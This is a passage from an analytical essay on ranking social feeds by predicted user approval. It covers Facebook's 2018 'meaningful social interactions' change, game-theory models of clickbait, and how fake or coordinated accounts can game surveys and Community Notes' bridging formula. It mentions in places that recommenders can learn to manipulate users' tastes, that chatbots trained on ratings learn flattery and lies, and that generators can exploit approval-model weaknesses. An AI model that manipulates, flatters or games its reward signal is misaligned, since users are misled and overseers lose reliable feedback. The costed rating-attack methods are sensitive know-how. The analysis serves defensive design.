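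That version also penalises changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how tastes would change under random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. In their simulation, a recommender with such a penalty avoided the manipulative changes and still produced engagement. But a random feed influences people too, and there is no particular reason to think its influence is good for them. The method also depends on predicting how tastes will respond to an untried ranking, and it will penalise some changes that people would welcome.

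Designers can instead remove the incentive by having the system plan as if its recommendations had no effect on users. For a feed, scoring one item at a time comes close to this and is much simpler. The feed then loses any benefits of planning ahead, such as introducing a difficult subject in a sensible order. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because no one can yet reliably distinguish teaching from manipulation.

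### Choosing posts and writing them

Much of this evidence comes from chatbots, which write their replies, whereas a feed ranker picks from existing posts. The closest comparison is best-of-n sampling, which also picks from a fixed set. By Gao and colleagues' formula, choosing the best of 3,000 candidates gives a KL divergence of about 7, and choosing from 30,000 raises it only to 9.3. With reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a generator can move much further from ordinary content than a ranker can.

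For the same increase in score, generating content isn't necessarily worse than ranking it. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the results looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher true score before it declined. The methods differ mainly in how far they can raise the approval model's score. A ranker can exploit a weakness in the approval model, or in Maria, only if somebody has already made a post that does so. Unlike the booking chatbot, it can't make up lies to tell her, though it can show her other people's.

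The pool is also larger than it looks, because earlier stages have narrowed it. If the approval model also guided those stages on X, it would in effect choose from all of the day's 500 million posts, with a divergence of up to about 19.

A feed is more at risk than many chatbots of learning tricks that work on a particular user, because it has a long record of each user and that same user judges what it shows. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on paid raters' judgements usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

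AI-generated video would narrow the remaining difference. If people upload videos made with general-purpose tools, the ranker still only selects, though from a larger and more varied pool. A platform could go further and use best-of-n, generating 20 versions of a video for Maria and showing her the one with the highest predicted approval. The cost of making videos would keep n fairly small. If the platform trained the generator on predicted approval, Maria would no longer be limited to what was in the pool. The generator could make videos that exploit weaknesses, in her or in the approval model, that no human producer had noticed. The platform could avoid this by using predicted approval only to choose among finished videos, although the approval model would still tend to overrate the chosen ones.

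## How producers would adapt to an approval objective

A ranker can show only what people have made, and its objective can change what they make. If a publisher finds that one kind of post reaches twice as many readers as another, it has good reason to make more of it. No large platform is known to have made approval its main objective, so nobody has seen how producers would adapt. The closest well-documented case is Facebook's 2018 change of objective, which the company presented as a move away from passive viewing and towards something people would value more.

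### Points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used leaked internal documents to show that Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the service.

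Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. The points were then multiplied by an amount that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before this adjustment, 34 significant comments earned more points than 1,000 likes, whether the comments congratulated or insulted the person who posted.

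Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook's ranking software had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the emphasis on anger, since "love" and "sad" got the same weight. Anger was also the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion for "love". At five points each, anger produced about 2 billion points a week and love 55 billion. Comments and reshares therefore probably did more than the angry emoji to change which posts succeeded.

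By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse.

### What parties and publishers told Facebook

In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote an internal report on what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and claimed that they tried to avoid these but ended up using what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had even changed their policies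 to do better on Facebook.

Publishers complained too. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018 about a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying. The post had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If half of those comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 240,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care were struggling, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

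The people making these claims have something to gain. A party that runs nasty campaigns has a reason to blame an algorithm for them, and BuzzFeed was losing readers. Its traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13 per cent lower than in the previous six months, according to the measurement firm Comscore. ABC News lost 12 per cent, Breitbart 46 per cent and the local news site Topix 53 per cent. Publishers with other ways to reach people can also adapt by leaving. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change had finally convinced them not to rely on Facebook for readers.

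Still, Facebook's own data scientists took the complaints seriously and concluded that publishers and parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, and that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more reach. Facebook replied publicly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is true of some divisions, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint about what producers had started to post.

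### What outsiders could measure

Outside evidence gives more support to the claim that rewards changed than to the claim that producers changed. Dominik Batorski, who founded a social media analytics firm in Poland, analysed the public posts of the main Polish parties. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021), he found that a mixture of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, but that negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares afterwards. However, Civic Platform, one of the two biggest parties, had already turned negative in 2015, after losing an election. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

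This doesn't refute the team's report of 80 per cent negative posts, because Batorski looked only at official pages and parties made many of their attacks elsewhere. Law and Justice's attacks on what it called LGBT ideology, for example, didn't appear on its main account. But his analysis does show that parties didn't all respond to the same ranking change in the same way.

Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence. In the United States, UPI (2022) describes a study of more than a thousand local party pages. Republican parties' posts got about twice as many shares as Democratic parties' in the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more often. A year earlier the Democrats had been ahead by nearly 50 per cent. According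 to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the shift came towards the end of 2018, and the researchers admit they can't identify its cause without access to the algorithm. The reversal could also have happened without any party changing what it wrote, because shares measure what readers did.

About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing especially well on Facebook. Nieman Lab reported the finding but cautioned that such articles might have become more popular even without the change.

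There is also evidence that negativity doesn't generally increase engagement. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative political posts got about 17 per cent fewer reactions and 18 per cent fewer comments than other political posts, with no significant difference in shares. However, the posts date from January 2020 to April 2024, and for most of that time Facebook gave angry reactions no weight. The researchers also counted reports of floods and murders as negative, and a party attacking its rivals may get quite different results. The findings do show that publishers can't all gain readers simply by being gloomy.

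### What Facebook altered afterwards

Facebook spent three years reducing the weights that its staff thought had caused trouble.

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut every emoji reaction from five likes to four |
| April 2019 | Began demoting posts with unusually many angry reactions |
| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, reduced the boost for posts likely to attract shares and comments as they spread |
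| 2020 | Cut every emoji reaction to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to two likes, and stopped counting one-character comments |
| August 2021 | Announced wider tests of giving less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts |

The integrity team wanted to extend the spring 2020 change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but not to launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions, which the points system measured.

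After Facebook cut the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is encouraging, although the reporting gives no figures. But it is little evidence of how producers responded, because the ranker could have caused all of these changes by selecting different posts from the same supply. The far-right Polish party Confederation, which did very well on Facebook, told the Post that it hadn't noticed much difference.

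Facebook tried to demote posts it considered harmful by halving their scores, but scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred and a few scored as much as a billion, so halving the highest scores made no difference. Predicted approval would avoid this problem because it is a probability and can't exceed 1. Halving it would always bring a post down to 0.5 or less, which would be enough to push it below many others.

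Facebook later demoted news and politics more broadly, and the result suggests that producers don't respond quickly to every change in reward. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that average reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations fell by 78 per cent over those years, while reactions to shops, restaurants, sports leagues and other non-news pages rose. Yet the news organisations posted more. Posting a link takes almost no effort once an article exists, so the number of posts may be the last thing to change. The tone of posts may be much more responsive, but the researchers didn't measure it.

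### Why quality and bait rise together

Producers compete with each other, and a model of that competition can show what an objective rewards once everyone has adjusted to it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse a game in which each producer makes one post and chooses its quality, q, and its bait, b. Bait means anything that attracts engagement but makes the post worse for the user, such as a misleading headline or an insult. In their main example:

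engagement = q + b

value to the user = q − b/t + α

cost to the producer = q + γb

Here t is the user's tolerance for bait, α is the value of a post that took no effort, and γ, which is always less than 1, is the cost of bait relative to quality. The platform shows the user the most engaging post among those with a value of at least zero, since the user would ignore or leave anything worse. A producer earns 1 if their post is shown and pays their costs either way.

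If t and α are both 1, a post can carry up to 1 unit of bait without any quality. At 1.2 units of bait it needs 0.2 units of quality to stay worth reading, and at 1.6 it needs 0.6. Producers who want to win therefore add quality mainly so they can add more bait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance and bait takes some effort to produce, posts with more bait never have less quality, so the best-researched articles in such a feed would also have the most irritating headlines.

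They looked for this pattern in the tweets from the 2023 Twitter audit, using the author's apparent anger as a measure of bait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence for the theory because likes are a form of engagement, so angry tweets may get more of them without being better.

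The model's more important results concern what users gain. Solving the example for two producers gives these averages for the post the user sees.

| Ranking | Cost of bait (γ) | Quality | Bait | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| At random | Any | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

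Random ranking gives producers no reason to make an effort, so the user gets effortless posts worth 1 each. Engagement ranking leads producers to improve their posts, but they also add enough bait to cancel the whole benefit to users. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and effortless posts have some value, engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random ranking. If effortless posts have no value, users get no value under either system.

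The table also shows, counterintuitively, that quality falls when bait takes more effort to make, because producers have to put into bait the effort they would have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms should publish their formulas, which would save producers the trouble of working out how to game them. But in this example, the user's gain falls from 0.08 to 0 as the effort needed to make bait falls to zero. Their advice therefore makes much more sense as a way to get better-made posts than as a way to benefit the users who read them.

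With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can beat random ranking if their tolerances for bait are fairly similar, but can do worse if they are very different. With many kinds of user whose tolerances are far apart, each producer aims at one small group and has little reason to invest. With ten such groups and free bait, average quality can be 0.1 or less under engagement ranking but 0.67 under quality ranking. In some of these cases, quality ranking even produces more engagement than engagement ranking does, so a platform that cared only about engagement would have reason to change its objective.

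The model assumes that users can judge a post before they open it. Much real clickbait works because they can't, so the limit that keeps value from falling below zero probably makes engagement ranking look better than it is.

### When approval changes nothing

Platforms can't observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could approximate it by asking some users for feedback, which is close to ranking by predicted approval. Whether this helps depends on how favourably users judge bait when asked.

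Suppose the platform ranks by q + ab, where a is the credit for bait. Under engagement a is 1, and an approval survey might reduce it to 0.6. If bait costs half as much as quality, this reduction doesn't change what producers do. Spending on bait still raises the score more than spending the same amount on quality, so they use as much bait as users will tolerate, and the user's gain stays at 0.08. If the survey reduces a to 0.4, spending on quality raises the score more, so producers drop bait altogether and the user's gain rises to 1.67.

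Real producers wouldn't switch so abruptly, since they have different costs and imperfect information. But the example shows how a company could introduce a better objective, see no change in what producers make, and wrongly conclude that objectives don't matter to them.

### Three properties of a signal

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how much weight a platform should put on each signal when producers will try to inflate it. They describe signals by three properties:

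- Faithfulness to value is how much more often a user takes the action on a better item than on a worse one. They define value as the user's judgement on reflection.
- Noise is the variance in the platform's predictions of the action, which is larger when there is less data.
- Resistance to strategy is how much it costs a producer to increase the action without improving the item.

For users, the best weight on each signal is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose predicted approval has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.8, while predicted likes have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so approval should get only a fifth of the total weight, although it is twice as faithful. If the platform collected enough survey answers to reduce approval's variance to 0.1, its share would rise to two thirds. Because people rarely answer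 surveys, a platform that wants to rely on approval may have to spend more on collecting answers than on designing the formula.

In this model, making a signal harder to inflate makes no difference to users. Each producer's effort on a signal is proportional to the signal's weight divided by the cost of inflating it. The two producers have the same costs, so their efforts are equal and cancel out, and the better item comes first exactly as often as it would have if neither had tried. The producers lose, because they spend on effort that gains them nothing. If a signal were four times as costly to inflate and its weight stayed the same, that wasted spending would fall to a quarter.

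That result assumes that producers can all inflate a signal with equal ease, which Facebook's experience makes doubtful. BuzzFeed had teams that specialised in viral posts, and a local newspaper with one reporter could hardly match them. When one side can inflate a signal more easily, the two sides' efforts no longer cancel out, and the signal will favour whoever is best at inflating it. Milli and colleagues also treat each item's value as fixed. They point out that their result wouldn't hold if effort made the item better. It also wouldn't hold for bait that made the item worse.

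They tested the weights on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, using monthly data from 2017. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed full value and set the value of other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". Weights that allowed for noise selected links with more value by this measure than Facebook's weights did, and the links contained less misinformation and came from better sources. The test shows that noise matters in practice, but it can't show what producers would have made for the new weights, because they had written all those posts for the old ones. The new weights also favoured "wow" alongside "love", whereas Facebook's staff found "wow" more often on toxic posts and misinformation. The new weights could therefore give producers a reason to make shocking posts, even though they performed well on existing ones.

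### One unit of effort

The importance of who gives the approval is easiest to see with a single producer. In an invented example, the owner of a political page has one unit of effort to divide between quality, q, and provocation, b. Engagement pays q + 2b. Her followers rather enjoy provocation, so their approval pays q + 1.2b. Her opponents like quality just as much but hate being provoked, so their approval pays q − b. An even average of the two groups pays:

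½(q + 1.2b) + ½(q − b) = q + 0.1b

| How she divides her effort | Engagement | Followers' approval | Opponents' approval | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quality | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half and half | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| All provocation | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

Her best choice is pure provocation under both engagement and followers' approval, and pure quality under the even average. Followers see most of a partisan page's posts, so they supply most of the survey answers about it. A platform that simply predicted each viewer's approval would therefore get results close to those in the followers' column.

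Giving opponents more than about 9 per cent of the weight is enough to change the producer's choice. If their share is s, provocation scores 1.2 − 2.2s per unit and quality scores 1. A mixed objective can reverse this effect. If it combines engagement with the even average, provocation scores higher again once engagement has more than about 47 per cent of the weight.

Optimising for followers' approval still helps, because it makes provocation less profitable. Under engagement she gains 1 by choosing provocation over quality, but under followers' approval only 0.2. If provocation also cost her 0.5 in lost advertising, she would keep provoking under engagement but stop under followers' approval. Most producers also get diminishing returns from making more of the same thing. If the payoffs reflected this by using the square roots of q and b, she would put 80 per cent of her effort into provocation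 under engagement, 59 per cent under followers' approval and 1 per cent under the even average.

The even average depends on opponents recognising good work, which they may refuse to do when it embarrasses them. Suppose she publishes a careful investigation of an opposing minister. If opponents rated it below −0.8 per unit of effort, the average would fall below 0.1 and provocation would again score higher.

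### Likely tactics

Producers seem likely to use six tactics under an approval objective. They have already used versions of two of them under engagement ranking, and the other four are conjecture.

| Tactic | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Attacks that the producer's own side endorses | Observed under engagement: parties reported using attacks on opponents because they worked |
| Requests for good ratings | Observed under engagement as requests for likes and one-character comments; conjecture for approval |
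| Flattering the audience | Observed in chatbots trained on user ratings; conjecture for producers |
| Sentimental stories | Conjecture |
| A false look of seriousness | Conjecture |
| Machine-written posts tuned to the approval model | Conjecture |

The safest prediction is that political parties would keep attacking the other side. They already know how to write attacks, and the Twitter audit's stated-preference feed contained more political tweets from the reader's own side than the engagement feed did. An approval objective would probably change the style of the attacks. Under an engagement objective, a post ranks higher when opponents reply to argue, so parties benefit from enraging them. If only the reader's approval counts, a party gains more by giving supporters a joke to enjoy among themselves. Public arguments might become less heated without much reducing each side's contempt for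 the other.

We can also expect producers to ask for good ratings. Until September 2020, a comment consisting of "yes" or a full stop counted as 15 likes on Facebook, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. A page owner could ask viewers to choose "satisfied" if a survey appears. At Kuaishou's response rate, a video with a million views gets up to 100 answers, so persuading ten more of those respondents to answer favourably would raise its measured approval by 10 percentage points. The model might then learn that videos containing such requests get good ratings, and promote other videos that contain them. Platforms can search for open requests fairly easily, but fake accounts and organised rating are harder to detect.

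Flattery would do better under an approval objective than it does under engagement. Maria might not reply to a post telling her that people who watch statistics lectures see through political lies, but she could well be glad to have seen it. Sentimental stories have a similar appeal. A video of a soldier coming home to his dog is pleasant to watch and hard to disapprove of, and a producer can stage one cheaply. Facebook made such posts more valuable when it raised the weight of "love" and "sad" reactions to that of two likes. These are conjectures, but comparing the posts that pages published before and after September 2020 would show whether they became more sentimental.

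Producers could exploit questions such as "Was this worth your time?" by making weak arguments look serious. They could add charts, footnotes and a calm voice, and viewers would feel that they had learned something. Asking viewers again after a correction would catch some of these posts, but many are too vague for anyone to correct.

Machine-written posts would make every other tactic easier. A producer could generate ten versions of a story, score them with a copy of the approval model, and publish the one with the highest score. The model would tend to overrate that version, just as a ranker tends to overrate its top choice. The platform would then choose among posts already selected this way, so the overestimates would accumulate. This tactic requires a good copy of the model, which producers would have if the platform published it, as X published its ranking code. Otherwise, they could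 train a rough substitute on data about which of their posts had reached many people.

Producers would generally find approval harder to learn than engagement. Likes and comments appear under a post within minutes, whereas survey answers are rare and go only to the platform, so producers would have to infer approval from changes in their posts' reach. But the approval model bases its predictions on user behaviour and features of posts, and producers could learn to reproduce those signals. If people who finish an article usually approve of it, the model will predict higher approval for articles that people finish, and producers will write articles that are easy to finish. Because the ranking uses predicted approval, it may be easier to manipulate than honest survey answers are.

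### Adaptation as the aim

Defenders of approval can reply that producers are supposed to adapt. If a science writer finds that careful explainers reach more people than angry summaries, and so writes more explainers, the objective is working as its designers intended. Some tactics on the list would also be harmless in moderation, such as telling a true and touching story about a dog.

Immorlica and colleagues' model supports this reply. In the example with two producers, ranking by quality raises the user's gain from 1 to 1.67, entirely because producers work harder. Milli and colleagues' model can't show this benefit because it treats all effort as manipulation. Each assumption suits some producers. A documentary maker who checks more facts to win approval improves the product, but a page owner who adds a request for ratings does not.

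Facebook's experience suggests that a platform's good intentions aren't enough. Its executives said they wanted time on the service to be valuable, but producers had no way to respond to that wish. They responded to comments and reshares, and the easiest way to get those was often to start an argument. An approval objective has a better chance because it rewards posts based on people's answers to roughly the right question. How much better depends on the survey. If asking followers later reduced the credit they gave provocation from 1.2 to 0.8, the page owner in the invented example would switch to quality, even if the survey didn't include her opponents.

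A platform could find out how producers respond, but not with an ordinary A/B test on a small group of users. Milli and colleagues also warn that tests on producers can interfere with tests on users. The platform could instead, for example, pick some language communities at random, rank everything in those languages by predicted approval for a year, and leave the others unchanged. Readers who used neither feed would then judge a random sample of what producers had published, including posts hardly anyone saw. An improvement in that sample would mean producers were making better things, whereas an improvement only in the posts at the top of the feed would mean the ranker was choosing better from the same supply.

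## Attacks on approval ratings and scoring by agreement across groups

A producer who can't win approval may be able to fake it. The owner of a political page could buy a few hundred accounts and use them to approve of her posts and disapprove of her rivals', without changing what she posts. How much she gains depends on how the platform collects ratings and how much weight it gives each account.

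### Predicting a trusted moderator

Christiano's *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), published the day after he proposed ranking feeds by surveyed preferences, applies a similar idea to online discussions. In "virtual moderation", a trusted moderator judges a few comments and a model predicts the moderator's verdict on the rest, mainly from how other users voted. If the moderator usually agrees with Ana and rarely with Ben, Ana's votes count for more.

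Only the moderator supplies the labels, so ballot stuffing seems pointless. An account that keeps voting for comments the moderator hides will soon lose its influence.

A reader commenting on the post found a way to exploit how the model learns. An attacker sets up five accounts and posts 20 comments bad enough that the moderator is sure to hide them. On each one, accounts 1, 3 and 4 vote up and accounts 2 and 5 vote down. The model's training data now contains 20 examples of this pattern, all on hidden comments. When a critic posts something the attacker dislikes, the five accounts vote on it in the same pattern, and the model predicts that the moderator would hide it.

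Honest votes counteract the fake ones, but a new comment has few honest votes. The attacker could also use simple AI tools to post so much junk that regular users get tired of voting on it, which would leave the model with mostly fake votes.

Christiano replied with a regret bound, which is a guarantee about a learning algorithm's total error. The total can exceed that of the best fixed rule, chosen with hindsight from some set of rules, by only a limited amount. One such rule ignores all the fake accounts. In the long run, then, the model should predict almost as well as if it had known from the start which accounts were fake. For one standard algorithm that chooses among N rules over T comments, with an error of at most 1 per comment, the guarantee is:

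total error ≤ error of the best fixed rule + √(T ln N / 2)

With 10,000 comments and 1,000 rules, the last term is about 186, or less than 2 per cent of the comments.

That is a good average, but 186 mistakes are more than enough for an attacker who wants to hide 50 comments by one critic. The bound limits how many errors the model makes but not which comments they affect. It also compares the model with the best rule for the same comments, some of which the attacker wrote. If the attacker posts junk that no rule can classify well, the best rule's error rises too, and the guarantee weakens.

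Christiano accepted that the scheme would give people a new reason to post spam that is hard to detect. He argued that it didn't make the worst case worse, since someone with enough convincing accounts to exploit it could ruin the forum anyway. The reader replied that real attackers often want a forum to work normally while they decide what others can't see. The reader seems right, and this applies even more to a large feed, where hiding one story before an election could be worth a lot of money. Christiano hadn't claimed that the scheme was secure. He thought a forum could try it because the stakes were low and existing voting systems were insecure too.

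Christiano also thought any defence would have to limit the attacker's supply of accounts. He had worked on related problems in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014). He suggested a forum might cope even if only about a tenth of the activity were honest, with each honest user rejecting around ten bad contributions. Without some barrier to creating accounts, he wasn't sure even a tenth of the activity would be honest. He thought the most workable arrangement was to rely mostly on relationships outside the forum, such as Facebook friendships, and to let strangers join by paying a modest fee or proving who they were. A more drastic option was to charge commenters the cost of evaluating each comment and to reward good contributions separately.

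### Volunteered votes and sampled surveys

A feed that predicts its users' approval is more exposed to attack than virtual moderation, because its labels come from the users. An attacker can corrupt both the answers and the behaviour that the model uses to predict them.

Volunteered votes are the easiest to flood. If anyone can rate any post, an attacker with 100 fake accounts can cast 100 votes on whichever post they choose. In a survey, the platform chooses who rates each post. If a platform with 100 million users picked 1,000 of them at random to judge a post, an attacker with 100,000 accounts, or 0.1 per cent of the total, would expect to receive only one of the 1,000 questions.

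Low response rates undo much of this protection, because a fake account can answer every question it gets. If an attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the accounts and 2 per cent of real users reply, which is a higher rate than Kuaishou gets, the 1,000 questions bring in about 20 honest answers and one fake one. The attacker then supplies almost 5 per cent of the answers.

Sampling views rather than users, as Kuaishou does, also makes manipulation easier, because anyone can add to a video's views by playing it. At Kuaishou's rates, a video with a million real views gets up to 100 answers. If fake accounts play the video another 10,000 times, they will see about 50 questionnaires and can answer every one. They would then supply a third of the answers with 1 per cent of the views.

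Inverse propensity weighting, which platforms use to correct for non-response, would also help here. It gives little weight to accounts that always answer, so the 50 fake answers would again count for about 1 per cent of the total. But the attacker can get round this by having the accounts ignore nearly all other questionnaires, so that they look like reluctant users, whose rare answers get extra weight. It is safer for the platform to draw a sample of users first and then choose which posts each of them judges.

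This protection causes interruptions and delay. Slashdot, a technology news site, long ago rationed the right to moderate comments, assigning it somewhat like jury duty. Lampe and Resnick found in *Slash(dot) and Burn* that users generally considered the results fair, but that much of a conversation could pass before moderators identified its best and worst comments.

### A score that counts who agrees

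Surveys and entry fees limit how many ratings an attacker can submit. A bridging score instead gives more weight to differences between the raters than to the number of ratings.

The best-known example is Community Notes, which began on Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X attaches a note to the post publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula at the centre of X's version:

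predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept is high for people who call most notes helpful. The two factors place raters and notes along a line that usually corresponds to left and right. The software infers these positions from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best reproduce them, so people who tend to disagree with each other end up at opposite ends. The product of the factors accounts for approval that comes from a rater and a note being on the same side. The note intercept is the approval left over, and X normally requires it to be above 0.40.

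In an invented example, every left-leaning rater has a factor of −0.5 and every right-leaning rater has +0.5. The overall mean and every rater's intercept are each 0.17, so the model predicts a rating of 0.34 before adding the note's terms.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Total helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | −0.75 | 0.235 |
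| Note B | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 54 | 0 | 0.56 |

Note A's average rating is 0.95 on the left and 0.20 on the right. The midpoint is 0.575, and subtracting 0.34 leaves an intercept of 0.235. The gap between the sides goes into the note factor. Note B's average rating is 0.90 on both sides, so its intercept is 0.56. X would show Note B, although Note A has 26 more helpful ratings.

The real software also penalises large values, so that a few ratings have less influence. With X's published penalties, the intercepts would be about 0.23 and 0.48, and the outcome would be the same. The penalties matter more when only one side has rated a note. If every rater had a factor of −0.5 and approved of the note, its intercept would stay below 0.30 however many raters there were.

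A one-sided group nearer the centre, however, could push a note's score to about 0.5 on its own if its raters had a factor of −0.2 and were unanimous. A separate rule covers this case by requiring at least four helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero. X also raises the threshold to 0.50 for notes that many raters have tagged with a complaint such as unreliable sources. The published code excludes notes with a factor of 0.5 or more in either direction, which would also rule out Note A.

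### Faking both sides

An attacker who understands the formula will recruit accounts that appear to disagree with each other. In the simplified example, 15 more helpful ratings from the right would raise Note A's average there from 0.20 to 0.54 and its intercept to just over 0.40. With the penalties included, the same result would take about 20 ratings. Thousands more ratings from the left would not have the same effect.

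Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, tested how easily someone could do this. An account's factor depends entirely on how it has rated past notes, so an attacker can choose a factor and work out the ratings that would produce it. The researchers trained a small model to predict each note's position from its text, then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes according to a plan. The accounts' factors ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers both sides.

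Next they calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 10.7 per cent of the notes that had at least ten ratings and an intercept below the median of 0.24. That figure assumes accounts anywhere from −1 to 1, and it falls to 7.0 per cent for the range that the simulated accounts reached. Notes that raters clearly disliked, with intercepts below −0.05, always needed at least ten extra ratings.

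The formula can also raise a note's intercept in response to a "not helpful" rating. This can happen when most of the note's raters sit close together on one side and like it, and the critic sits further out on the same side. Finding the note's values amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' factors, and the intercept is the line's height at zero. If the fans are at −0.5 and a critic appears at −1, the line tilts upwards to the right, and its height at zero increases.

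Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack with ten accounts would cost $30.50, made up of $3 a month for each account's phone number and 5 cents for each rating. The estimate counts only the ratings on the target note. If each account first casts 100 ratings to establish a position, that adds $50 at the same price. But the accounts are reusable, so someone who attacked 100 notes in a month would pay about 80 cents for each, plus the initial $50.

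These calculations cover only the formula, and X adds other checks. It looks for groups of accounts that often rate the same notes, which makes it risky for an attacker to reuse accounts. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and following this research it added a filter that recalculates each note's score from those requested ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the overall score, the note doesn't appear. An attacker can't choose which notes X will ask an account to rate. If X asked 1 per cent of contributors, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts, costing about $3,000, to get ten requested ratings.

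X now combines random sampling with a bridging score, which measures agreement across groups. Sampling helps guard against fake accounts, which the score doesn't distinguish from real people, and the score helps keep the larger side from outvoting the smaller.

### Taking notes down

Blocking agreement can be easier than faking it. In the simplified example, 17 accounts that look right-leaning could bring Note B's intercept just under 0.40 by rating it unhelpful. X lets some notes keep their status until their intercept falls below 0.39, which would raise the number of accounts needed to 19.

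Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated this on a larger scale in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known opinions and ran X's open-source code on the resulting ratings. When about 20 per cent of the raters worked together against good notes from one side, none of those notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes unevenly, as few as 5 per cent could be enough. X removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but this stops working once there are enough attackers to change the verdicts.

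About 1.15 million accounts had rated notes by June 2025, so an attacker who needed 5 per cent of them would need roughly 58,000 accounts, at a cost of about $170,000 a month in phone numbers. Suppressing one side's notes in general would therefore take a government or a very large movement, though a small group might be able to affect a single note.

Such a group can use its followers instead of fake accounts. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, a channel on the messaging app Telegram, then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least twenty other similar requests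 from that channel and one other.

The sequence doesn't prove that the request worked, since notes can lose their status for ordinary reasons. But the case is realistic, and phone checks and entry fees can't prevent it because the subscribers are real people. Sampling is a better defence, since X would ask few of the subscribers about that note. Since March 2025, X's documentation has also listed sudden bursts of ratings among the signs that a note may not keep its status.

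### Honest people who coordinate

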